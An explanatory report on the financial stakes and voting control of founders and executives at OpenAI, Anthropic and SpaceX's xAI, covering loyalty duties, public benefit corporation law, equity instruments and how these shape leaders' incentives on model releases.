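# Financial conflicts of interest of founders and executives at AI labs, and the ways of recovering improper gains

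## The companies, the people and the duty of loyalty

A person has a financial conflict of interest when they stand to gain or lose money from a decision they must make for an organisation. Such conflicts are common in business, but they are unusually large at AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Founders and executives own shares in the labs they run, and some also own parts of businesses that supply the labs, buy from them or compete with them. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, revealed in court in 2026 that his stake in the company was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

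OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic makes Claude. Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, owns xAI, which makes Grok. If a leader of one of these companies profits improperly, company law, charity law, tax law and private contracts each offer a way to recover the money. The available remedies depend on the organisation's legal form and the duties the leader owed it.

### Conflict and wrongdoing

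A person can have a conflict of interest and still behave properly, because the conflict comes from their position and doesn't depend on what they do. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, a paper on research ethics, describes a conflict as "only the potential or tendency for biased behavior to occur". The *Form 1023* guidance for new charities from the IRS, the US tax agency, gives the typical example of a director who votes on a contract between the charity and a business the director owns. The agency recommends a written policy under which the director tells the board all the relevant facts and stays out of the vote.

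A practical reason to write rules about conflicted positions as well as bad acts is that motives are hard to prove, and people are poor judges of how far money has influenced their own opinions.

The duty of loyalty is the legal duty of directors and officers to put the organisation's interests before their own. Suppose a bakery company with three directors needs a delivery van, and one director owns a garage that has a suitable van worth $20,000. If she recommends it at $30,000, hides that she owns the garage and votes for the purchase, she has moved $10,000 from the company to herself and broken the duty. If she tells the other two that she owns the garage and leaves the room, and they check prices and pay $20,000, the bakery gets a van at a fair price and she has not broken the duty, even though she still has a conflict of interest.

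Many large American companies, including Anthropic, incorporate in Delaware, and Delaware law then governs their directors' duties wherever their offices are. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, the duty of loyalty bars directors from steering the corporation into an unfair deal in which they have an interest, profiting from its confidential information, or taking unreasonable steps to keep their seats. Directors also owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before deciding. They breach it only if they are grossly negligent, and even then a company's charter (its founding document) can excuse them from paying damages. Because no charter can excuse them from paying for disloyalty, people trying to recover money usually try to show a breach of loyalty.

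A conflict also changes how closely a court reviews the decision. Delaware courts normally apply the "business judgment rule". Under this rule, a court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turned out badly, if most of the directors had no conflicting interest and acted carefully and in good faith. If a majority did have a conflicting interest, the directors will generally have to show that the deal was entirely fair to the corporation.

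### Charity, company and public benefit corporation

Loyalty has to be loyalty to something, and the AI labs have used three legal forms that answer the question differently.

In an ordinary company, directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders. Courts rarely interfere when directors decide that treating customers or the public well is good business, but the aim is still the stockholders' return.

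A charity has no stockholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that the directors owe their duties to the charity's stated purpose. Typically, only the directors themselves and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. According to the IRS, a charity that serves private interests "more than insubstantially" acts against its charitable purpose and can lose its tax exemption. Excessive pay for a person in authority counts as serving a private interest.

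The public benefit corporation, or PBC, sits between the two. It is a for-profit company with stockholders, but the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

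The balancing duty is weaker than it sounds, because the statute gives the people affected by a PBC's conduct no claim against its directors. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, going public would lower the threshold from $30 billion in shares to $2 million.

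Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company cases, first ruled on these duties on July 29, 2026. Investors had lent a private PBC money on terms that would raise their ownership from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued the committee of independent directors that had negotiated the deal. Directors of an ordinary company who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. The court dismissed the claims, holding that a PBC's directors must still balance a wider set of interests when they sell control. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, read the ruling as giving boards "significant protection and flexibility". They are partners in a law firm named on the cover of Anthropic's prospectus, but their reading fits the statute, under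 which a PBC director satisfies the duty with a decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

Much therefore depends on whether a director is "disinterested". Under the statute, a director's ownership of the PBC's stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest in balancing profit against the public benefit, unless the same ownership would create a conflict in an ordinary company. Where there is no conflict, failing to strike the balance is not a breach of loyalty unless the charter makes it one.

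### How the companies took their present form

OpenAI began as a charity. In its founding announcement of December 11, 2015, OpenAI (2015) described its research as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Sam Altman and Elon Musk were co-chairs, and Brockman was chief technology officer. Musk left the board in February 2018.

The charity then needed more money than donors were likely to give. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could hold a share of future profits up to a cap. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit, which kept control. Under the conflict-of-interest rule in the announcement (OpenAI, 2019), only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where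 investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts.

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Employees threatened to resign en masse and move to Microsoft, the company's main investor and supplier of computing power. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

On October 28, 2025 OpenAI announced a recapitalisation that replaced the capped returns of 2019 with conventional stock, which rises in value with the company. The profit-making arm became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the new company's stock at closing, worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation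 appoints the PBC's directors and can replace them at any time.

The Foundation is still a charity. *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, by the nonprofit law scholar Ellen Aprill, argues that it still qualifies as a public charity and has not become a private foundation, a category with its own tax rules. The paper also works through what would follow if it had. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the PBC's board when the new structure took effect. They owe loyalty to the Foundation's charitable purpose while also having to strike the three-way balance required of the PBC's directors. Musk sued over OpenAI's turn towards profit and lost in May 2026 because he had filed too late.

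Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share, and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Combs put its value at $1.5 trillion (*Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, 2026). Two of its seven co-founders, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, run the company, and Daniela Amodei also chairs the board. Anthropic's prospectus, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes "novel" governance in which a trust elects most of the directors and a single share held by the co-founders carries just over half of the general stockholder vote.

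Musk launched xAI in 2023. It bought the owner of the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI effective February 2, 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) accounts for both purchases as deals "between entities under common control", which means Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026.

Unlike the other two, SpaceX is an ordinary company with no public benefit in its legal form, and it is a Texas corporation, so Delaware's rules do not govern its directors. Its charter also leaves Musk, who also runs the carmaker Tesla, free to engage in businesses that compete directly with SpaceX, as Fortune's *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus* (2026) reports. Starting a rival to one's own company is a classic form of disloyalty, but SpaceX's investors bought their shares with this permission already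 in place.

| Company | Legal form | Chief executive | President | Stock market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group | PBC under a charity's control | Sam Altman | Greg Brockman | Filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 |
| Anthropic | PBC | Dario Amodei | Daniela Amodei | Listed November 2026 |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Ordinary company (Texas) | Elon Musk | Gwynne Shotwell | Listed June 2026 |

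OpenAI had not set a date when it filed. Altman had earlier said he was "0%" excited about running a public company (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman was '0%' excited to be a CEO*).

### Why a leader's money matters for safety

Leaders' financial stakes are a concern mainly because they could encourage leaders to release models too soon. A lab that releases a model sooner may win customers and investors, which raises its share price, but testing delays the release. If the model then helps someone commit a serious crime, or behaves in ways its makers did not intend, much of the harm falls on people who own no shares.

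Suppose, for example, that a chief executive owns 2% of a lab worth $1 trillion. Releasing a model three months early would add $20 billion to the lab's value, but it carries an extra 1% chance of a disaster that would wipe out the company and cost outsiders $5 trillion. The company's expected loss from the disaster is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so shareholders come out $10 billion ahead on average, including $200 million for the chief executive. Outsiders lose $50 billion on average, so the early release leaves the world as a whole about $40 billion worse off on average.

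The same figures also partly support the opposing view that ownership makes a leader careful. If the chance of disaster rose to 3%, the company's expected loss would be $30 billion, more than the $20 billion gain, and a chief executive who owned shares would wait. One who had no shares but a large bonus for shipping on time would go ahead. Compared with a salary or an annual bonus, shares that a leader must keep for years tie the leader's wealth much more closely to the company's long-run value, which a scandal or an accident can destroy.

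So ownership aligns a leader's interests with those of the shareholders, but not with those of everyone else. In the example, an owner who cares only about money holds back the release once the risk passes 2%, but for the world as a whole, the release stops being worthwhile at a third of 1%. When the risk is between those two levels, a stake gives the leader an incentive to go ahead anyway, and a larger stake strengthens that incentive. Real leaders also care about other things, such as their reputations and their families' safety, and a true catastrophe would harm them too. This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because each leader would still bear only a small part of the total harm.

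The other defence of equity is that it helps labs recruit. In 2019 OpenAI expected to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, and said it would attract employees with "startup-like equity". Able researchers can choose between labs, and a lab that paid only salaries would probably lose many of them to rivals that may be less careful. This is a strong argument for giving staff some shares, but a weaker one for leaving a leader's stake unlimited or letting people with stakes decide safety questions alone. OpenAI's own 2019 rules accepted the need for limits on both.

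*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* extends the concern beyond the chief executive to employees and technology partners. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to drop their social commitments under market pressure. The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent this by weakening shareholders, but then gave large claims on future profit to employees and technology partners. It calls these groups "superstakeholders" and argues that the boards could not do without them. Its main example is November 2023, when staff and Microsoft together reversed the OpenAI board's decision to fire Sam Altman, although the board had full legal power to make it.

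The episode is good evidence that people with equity had the leverage. Their motives for using it are less clear, because employees who admired Altman, or who thought the board had handled the dismissal badly, would have signed the same threat. We also can't tell from the episode whether any model came out earlier than it would have if nobody at OpenAI had owned a share.

Company law is mostly about a different kind of conflict, in which a director has a personal interest in a deal the company makes. A PBC director who owns stock and votes for an early release has no conflict because of the stock alone, however many billions it is worth. But if the same director votes to buy chips from a company in which he or she has a private stake, the duty of loyalty applies in full.

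## How founders and executives come to own part of a lab

Leaders of AI labs get most of their wealth from shares, or from contracts that can turn into shares, and very little from salary. Musk's salary at SpaceX has been $54,080 a year since 2019, according to SpaceX. These contracts pay out on different events, so the kind a leader holds affects which decisions would make them richer.

### Founder stock, options and vesting

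Founder stock is the shares that founders buy when they set up a company. It costs almost nothing, because the company doesn't yet own anything. If four people start a lab and each buys 25 million shares at a hundredth of a cent each, each founder pays $2,500 and owns a quarter of the company.

An investor then pays $100 million for 25 million new shares, or $4 a share. The lab now has 125 million shares, so each founder's stake falls from 25% to 20%, which is called dilution. Each founder still has 25 million shares, now worth $100 million on paper, so the dilution hasn't made them poorer. After many such rounds, founders can hold a small percentage of a very valuable company. Dilution also happens when a company sells new shares as it lists on a stock exchange. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A#2* (2026), the new shares in its offering would cut Musk's stake in one class of stock from 12.3%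 to 11.3% without changing the number of shares he held.

Investors usually insist on vesting, so that a founder who leaves after a month can't keep a quarter of the company. On a common schedule, a quarter of the shares vest all at once after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the next three years. If one of the four founders leaves after two years, the lab can buy back the unvested half of that founder's shares for $1,250, their original price.

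An executive who joins later can't buy shares at a hundredth of a cent, because they are worth more by then. Companies often grant options instead, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed "exercise price", usually the share's value on the day of the grant. In October 2025 SpaceX granted Gwynne Shotwell, its president, options on about 3.5 million shares at $42.40 each, and valued the grant at $76.8 million. Less than eight months later it sold shares to the public at $135 (*Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026). That gave Shotwell a paper gain of $92.60 a share, or about $328 million. She can't collect any of it until September 2027, when a fifth of the options vest. The rest vest monthly until September 2031, and all the vesting depends on her still working there. If the share price had dropped below $42.40, she could have left the options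 unused and lost nothing.

Companies also grant restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises to hand over shares later. The holder pays no exercise price, so an RSU keeps some value even if the share price falls.

Before a company lists on a stock exchange, its shares are hard to sell. In a tender offer, the company or outside investors offer to buy shares from staff at a set price for a limited time. Anthropic staff could sell shares in a 2026 tender offer that valued the company at $350 billion. They kept so many that buyers could not get all they wanted, according to Whalesbook's *Anthropic Sale Held at $350B Valuation as Employees Keep Shares, Eye IPO*. Tender offers weaken the argument that ownership makes leaders careful, since leaders lose nothing on shares they have already sold if a later scandal lowers the price.

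### Anthropic's seven founders

Anthropic's co-founders are rich almost entirely because of shares they already own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, took their holdings from the company's October 2026 filing. The holdings ranged from about 232 million to about 244 million shares, and Dario Amodei held 240.6 million. At the offer price of $83, 240 million shares were worth about $19.9 billion, and the seven founders' shares together about $140 billion. Investors had paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share that spring, so the offer price added nearly $6 billion to each founder's paper wealth.

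Each total included about 2.8 million options and RSUs that the founder could turn into shares within 60 days. The founders held the other 99% as shares, either directly or through trusts. They could collect slightly less than these figures because they would have to pay the exercise price on their options.

Lichtenberg estimated that Anthropic had about 16.9 billion shares, counting options and similar rights as if holders had already converted them into stock. On that basis, each founder owned about 1.4% of the company before its public offering. Anthropic then issued about 1.1 billion new shares to the public, which reduced each founder's stake to about 1.3%.

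Anthropic's seven founders also sold a small part of their holdings in its IPO. Each sold roughly 3.38 million shares, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*. This matches Anthropic's (2026) announcement that existing holders were selling 23,648,646 shares, which is exactly seven times 3,378,378. Each founder received about $280 million and kept more than 98% of their holding.

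The co-founders' stakes are nearly equal by design. Anthropic pays all its co-founders the same, according to *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026), and a pay consultant whom Gerut interviewed called this unusual. The equal treatment covers only the seven people Anthropic counts as co-founders. Benjamin Mann has worked there since the start and is often called a co-founder too, but the filing leaves him out of the group and does not give his stake.

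Dario and Daniela Amodei each earned a salary of $654,167 in 2025, which rose to $1.4 million in July 2026. Anthropic also granted each of them about 2.9 million RSUs during 2026, worth roughly $244 million at the offer price. The RSUs began to vest only once the company listed, and they continue to vest quarterly over several years if the holder stays. The grants are only about 1% of what the Amodeis already own, so the share price matters far more to them than these vesting conditions, which would give most executives a powerful reason to want a listing and then to stay. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, though the pledge isn't legally binding.

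### Musk's shares and performance awards

Musk owns a much larger part of his company. He held 48.4% of SpaceX on June 30, 2026, a stake worth about $907 billion at the mid-August share price, according to *Elon Musk’s SpaceX stake valued at nearly $907 billion after IPO* (Chowdhury, 2026). That figure includes shares he may never get to keep. At the $135 offer price, the parts of his holding listed in the prospectus are worth the following amounts.

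| Part of Musk's holding | Number of shares | Value at $135 a share |
|---|---|---|
| Shares held through trusts | 4.77 billion | $643 billion |
| Vested options, exercise price about $8.40 | 350 million | $44 billion after paying the exercise price |
| Restricted shares that vest only if SpaceX meets its targets | 1.30 billion | $176 billion if all of them vest |

Without the restricted shares, Musk's 48.4% would be about 39%. He wrote in August that "a bunch of it" would vest only after extremely good results.

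The restricted shares are performance awards, which vest when the company reaches set targets. SpaceX's board granted Musk 1 billion of them in January 2026, in 15 nearly equal parts. Each part has its own market value target, from $500 billion for the first to $7.5 trillion for the last. For any part to vest, SpaceX must reach that target and have established a permanent colony of at least one million people on Mars, and Musk must still work at the company. SpaceX's market value briefly passed $2 trillion after it listed in June, above the first four targets, but no shares could vest because the colony condition had not been met.

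The other 302 million restricted shares began as an award from xAI. In November 2025 xAI promised Musk shares at each of 12 valuation levels, and he reached the first level before SpaceX bought the company. SpaceX took over the promise and issued him about 25 million ordinary shares for the first level, worth $3.4 billion at the later offer price. In March 2026 it cancelled those shares and the rest of the award, and gave him the restricted shares in return, almost exactly 12 times the number he had already earned. They vest in 12 parts as SpaceX's market value rises from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion, but only if the company also completes data centres in space that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year.

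Financially, Musk exchanged shares he had already earned for a larger number that he may never earn. But each new share carries ten votes instead of one, and he can vote all of them before they vest. An award with remote targets can therefore give its holder voting power long before it pays any money.

Performance awards also depend on the board leaving the targets alone. In 2024 SpaceX granted Bret Johnsen, its chief financial officer, 4 million options that would vest as the company generated spare cash above a baseline. In January 2026 the board switched to a measure of operating profit that leaves out several costs, including depreciation and share-based pay. A company spending heavily on data centres can have healthy profits on that measure and little spare cash, so this spending no longer counts directly against Johnsen's award. A board may still have good reasons for such a change.

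### Profit interests

Partnerships and limited liability companies (LLCs) don't have ordinary stock, so they often reward staff with profit interests. The holder of a profit interest shares in the firm's future profits and growth, but not in the value the firm had when the interest was granted. OpenAI's for-profit arm began as a partnership, so the rules for dividing a partnership's gains are relevant to how its leaders became rich.

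In the United States, the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 93-27* (1993) classifies a partnership grant by what the new partner would receive if the partnership sold everything it owned at a fair price on the day of the grant and paid the proceeds to its partners. If the new partner would receive anything, the grant is a "capital interest", which the IRS treats as pay and taxes at once. Otherwise, it is a "profits interest", and the IRS generally doesn't tax the grant.

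Suppose an executive receives a 2% profit interest when a firm is worth $1 billion. Leaving aside later dilution, the payout on a sale is:

payout = 2% × (sale price − $1 billion)

The executive gets nothing if the firm sells for $1 billion or less. If it sells for $10 billion, the executive gets 2% of the $9 billion of growth, or $180 million. An ordinary 2% shareholding would pay $200 million. The $20 million difference is 2% of the first $1 billion, which belongs to the earlier owners.

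The favourable tax treatment doesn't apply if the income is highly predictable, like income from safe bonds, if the holder disposes of the interest within two years, or if it is a limited partner's interest in a publicly traded partnership. The IRS's *CCA 201348012* explains that a later rule generally applies the test on the grant date, even if the interest hasn't vested, and that the holder owes no tax when it vests.

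Whether the grant is really worth zero therefore depends on the firm's value on the day of the grant. Suppose the partners in the example wrote down $1 billion when the firm was worth $1.5 billion. An immediate sale would then pay the executive 2% of the extra $500 million, so the "zero-value" grant was really a gift of $10 million. An insider who helps choose the valuation has a reason to choose a low one. In 2023 the US Tax Court held that the best evidence of a firm's value is a real deal between independent parties at about the same time, according to Debevoise's *Profits Interest Ruling* (2023). A young research lab may not have had such a deal, which makes its value hard to estimate.

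### OpenAI's capped units and their conversion

A profit interest pays its holder only above a certain value, while the stakes OpenAI offered investors and employees in 2019 capped the holder's return. OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each partner. TechCrunch gave the example of a first-round investor who put in $10 million and could receive up to $1 billion, or 100 times the investment. If that investor's share of the profits had reached $3 billion, OpenAI's nonprofit would have received the other $2 billion.

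*Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* relays press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it about every four years. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. The same article says it was unclear how employees' equity worked. Employees' returns were also capped, but since employees had not invested money, their cap must have been based on something other than a multiple of investment.

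In October 2025, ordinary stock replaced these stakes, and the nonprofit exchanged its right to everything above the caps for 26% of the company. The new stake is much better for the nonprofit if most investors would never have reached their caps, because the old right would then have been worth little. But if OpenAI becomes so profitable that nearly all investors would have reached a cap, most of the later gains will go to private shareholders instead of to the nonprofit, as they would have under the old terms.

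The conversion also changed what OpenAI's leaders stand to gain. Someone who had reached the old cap would have made no more money from further growth, whereas a holder of ordinary stock gains whenever its price rises.

### Brockman's stake and Altman's lack of one

Brockman testified in May 2026 that he had invested no money in OpenAI to get his stake of nearly $30 billion, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, the stake is about 3.5% of the company. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked why Brockman had not given most of the stake to the nonprofit, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports.

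Brockman replied that he had received the stake in 2018, when nothing suggested that OpenAI would succeed financially, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). ChatGPT did not yet exist. He added that he and his colleagues had built the company "through blood, sweat and tears" since Musk left. Daily Tribune (2026) reports that he also called money secondary to his work and credited thousands of employees with OpenAI's growth.

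Brockman's defence is a good answer to the complaint that he paid nothing, because founders commonly earn their shares mainly through work, and a stake in a lab with no product could easily have ended up worthless. It is a weaker answer to Molo's question, because Brockman was helping to run a charity when he received a private stake in the business it controlled. The work of thousands of employees also helps explain why OpenAI is valuable, but it is a weaker reason for one person to own 3.5% of it. Whether the grant was fair depends mainly on what the stake was worth in 2018, what Brockman gave in return and who approved it. The stake's value in 2026 can't settle the question, because a fair grant can still become worth billions.

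Altman, by contrast, has repeatedly said that he has no direct equity in OpenAI, and he confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Y Combinator invests in young companies, and Altman was running it when he co-founded OpenAI. He also testified that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million at the start and gave early employees equity interests of his own worth "a multiple of that".

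Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, so he has less to gain personally than Brockman if its share price rises, and less to lose if it falls. The argument that ownership makes leaders careful therefore applies less to him. A chief executive without shares can still have a financial interest in the lab, because the board can grant stock later and the executive can own parts of other companies that do business with the lab.

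### What each instrument rewards

| Instrument | When the holder gains | What it mainly rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Founder stock, once vested | Whenever the share price rises | Growth |
| Option | When the price is above the exercise price and the option has vested | Growth and continued service |
| RSU | When it vests, which at Anthropic also required a listing | Continued service, and sometimes a listing |
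| Tender offer | When the holder sells | A high price before the company lists |
| Performance award | When the company meets the targets | Whatever the board chose as a target |
| Profit interest | When the firm shares out profits or sells for more than its value at the grant | Growth, often through a sale |
| Capped unit | When the firm shares out profits, up to the cap | Growth up to a limit |

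Options and profit interests reward risk-taking more than shares do. Suppose a lab's shares trade at $100, and its leaders can release a risky model that is equally likely to move the price to $150 or to $40. The average result is $95, so a shareholder can expect to lose $5 a share and should oppose the release. An executive whose options have an exercise price of $100 makes $50 a share if the release succeeds and loses nothing if it fails, for an average gain of $25 a share.

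The effect weakens as the share price rises far above the exercise price. Musk's options have an exercise price of about $8.40, so they behave almost exactly like shares when the stock trades at $135. Each dollar the share price falls reduces his gain by nearly a dollar per option. The temptation to gamble is therefore greatest for executives with new options and little other stock, and smaller for founders who have held shares for years.

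Service conditions create a different pressure. If Shotwell resigned before the end of September 2027, she would lose her entire October 2025 grant, worth about $328 million at the offer price. An executive in that position who thinks a model is unsafe has a strong financial reason not to resign in protest, and also a reason not to anger anyone who could dismiss them. In contrast, founders whose shares have vested can leave and keep nearly everything.

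## Voting control without matching ownership

A share normally gives its holder a claim on the company's profits and a vote on who runs it. If every share carries one vote, anyone who wants half the votes has to own half the company. A company can separate votes from profits by issuing several classes of share, which investors call a dual-class structure even when there are more than two classes. Anthropic's seven co-founders each own about 1.3% of the company but together hold more than half of the general shareholder vote. A trust with no claim on the profits elects most of Anthropic's directors.

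### Anthropic's five classes of share

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes, the same as Class A |
| F | The Founder LLC, a company the seven co-founders set up (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
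| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, or LTBT (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Amazon and Google, Anthropic's largest outside owners, hold Class N stock, which has no vote on most matters. Amazon held 14.6% of the company's stock after the IPO and Google held 13.4%, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). If either sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A and gain votes. Amazon and Google also have leverage apart from voting, because they supply Anthropic's computing power and have promised it money on conditions set by contract.

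### The founders' share

The single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of three of the seven directors. The co-founders also vote their own Class A shares, so their combined share of the vote is higher. New stock can't dilute the 50.1%. If Anthropic doubled the number of its other shares by selling new ones, the founders' ownership would halve, but the Class F share would gain enough votes to stay at 50.1%.

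Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes before the IPO. In September 2026 the company was asking its shareholders to approve voting control for its seven co-founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Public investors bought shares later, after Anthropic had warned them in its prospectus that they generally could not affect the outcome of any stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

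The seven members of the Founder LLC decide by majority how to vote the share, so any four of them can direct it, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Those four would own only about 5% of the company.

If a majority can't agree, the Class F votes generally follow the Class A votes in proportion, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Seven members can deadlock on a yes-or-no vote only if someone abstains, but if one left, the remaining six could split three to three. A deadlock among the founders would generally let the other shareholders decide. If Class A holders voted 60% for a proposal and 40% against, the Class F votes would also divide 60 to 40, and the proposal would pass.

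A co-founder can stay in the LLC by keeping 2% of the Class A shares they held at the IPO. Each founder can therefore give away 98% of their shares and still have a say, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The 2% minimum is about 4.7 million shares, worth about $390 million at the offer price but less than 0.03% of the company.

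The Class F share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. If only three founders remained, each with the minimum holding, any two of them could direct a majority of the general vote while owning about 0.05% of the company. The founders can also name successors in a confidential, ranked list, according to Dina's *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (2026), so outside shareholders may not know who would take over.

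### The trust that elects most of the board

The LTBT is older than the founders' share. Stockholders normally choose a PBC's directors and can replace them, so directors who put the public benefit ahead of profit may lose their seats. Anthropic added the trust to address this risk. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) presents it as the company's main innovation on the standard PBC form.

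The trust elects four of the seven directors. At the time of the IPO, it had four trustees and one empty seat. The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals, and the existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote. Trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they influence the company mainly through the directors they pick. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

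The trust has a majority on the board only if it fills all four of its seats. In early October 2026 one was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops. Under the new charter, filling one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval, so the trust may not get its first choice for that seat.

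An early essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust and that Anthropic had not published the details. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a Harvard Law paper which found that a large enough majority of investors could end the trust. The paper still preferred Anthropic's arrangement to OpenAI's.

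Anthropic published the trust agreement with its IPO filing in October. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote on certain protections through their Class E shares, which they lose if they join a competitor.

The founders can't overrule the trust without employees' support. But employees also own valuable stock, and many joined because they admired the founders. If Anthropic's trustees opposed the founders on a decision that would make everyone at the company richer, the employees might well back the founders, as OpenAI's staff backed Altman in 2023.

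### Charity proxies and the Nasdaq exemption

Dario Amodei also controls some votes on shares he doesn't own. Two charities that hold Anthropic stock have given him irrevocable proxies, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). An irrevocable proxy lets its holder vote someone else's shares, and the owner can't withdraw it.

The proxies make little difference while the founders agree, because the Class F share decides the general vote by itself. They would matter more in a deadlock, or if the Class F share no longer existed. A proxy could also let a founder give shares to charity and still control their votes.

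Nasdaq treats a company as "controlled" if one person or group holds more than half of the voting power to elect its directors. Such a company does not need a majority of independent directors, or independent committees to set executives' pay and nominate directors. The reasoning is that the controller can choose the board anyway. Its audit committee must still be independent.

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's power over the board, and uses it to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating and governance committee. The trustees must notify this committee before they appoint a new trustee. The notice gives Amodei, a co-founder, an early chance to object to someone who would help choose most of the board she chairs, though it doesn't give her a veto.

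### How a small stake changes a controller's incentives

In 2000 the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk, Reinier Kraakman and George Triantis set out a model of what can go wrong when someone controls a company but owns little of it. In the model, a controller owns a fraction *a* of the shares and has to choose between two projects. Each project creates a total value *V*. Part of that value, *B*, is a private benefit that goes only to the controller, and all the shareholders split the rest. The controller therefore receives:

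controller's gain = *a*(*V* − *B*) + *B*

Suppose one project creates less total value but gives the controller a larger private benefit. Comparing the controller's gain from each project shows that the controller prefers the worse one whenever:

value lost < ((1 − *a*) / *a*) × extra private benefit

For a controller who owns half the shares, the factor (1 − *a*) / *a* is 1, so the controller gains from taking an extra private dollar only if doing so destroys less than a dollar of total value. The factor grows quickly as the stake shrinks.

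Each Anthropic founder owned about 1.4% of the company just before the IPO. Suppose one founder could single-handedly steer a contract to a business he or she privately owned, and gain $100 million from it. The founder would come out ahead unless the deal destroyed more than about $7 billion of value, or about 70 times the gain. At that point the shareholders would be about $7.1 billion worse off, including the $100 million that went to the founder, but the founder would bear only 1.4% of their loss, or about $100 million.

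No founder can direct the Class F share alone, so a factor of 70 overstates the danger. If all seven acted together and split the benefit, their joint stake of about 10% would give a factor of 9. A $100 million benefit would then be worth taking for them only if it destroyed less than $900 million. If only four acted together, the factor would be about 17.

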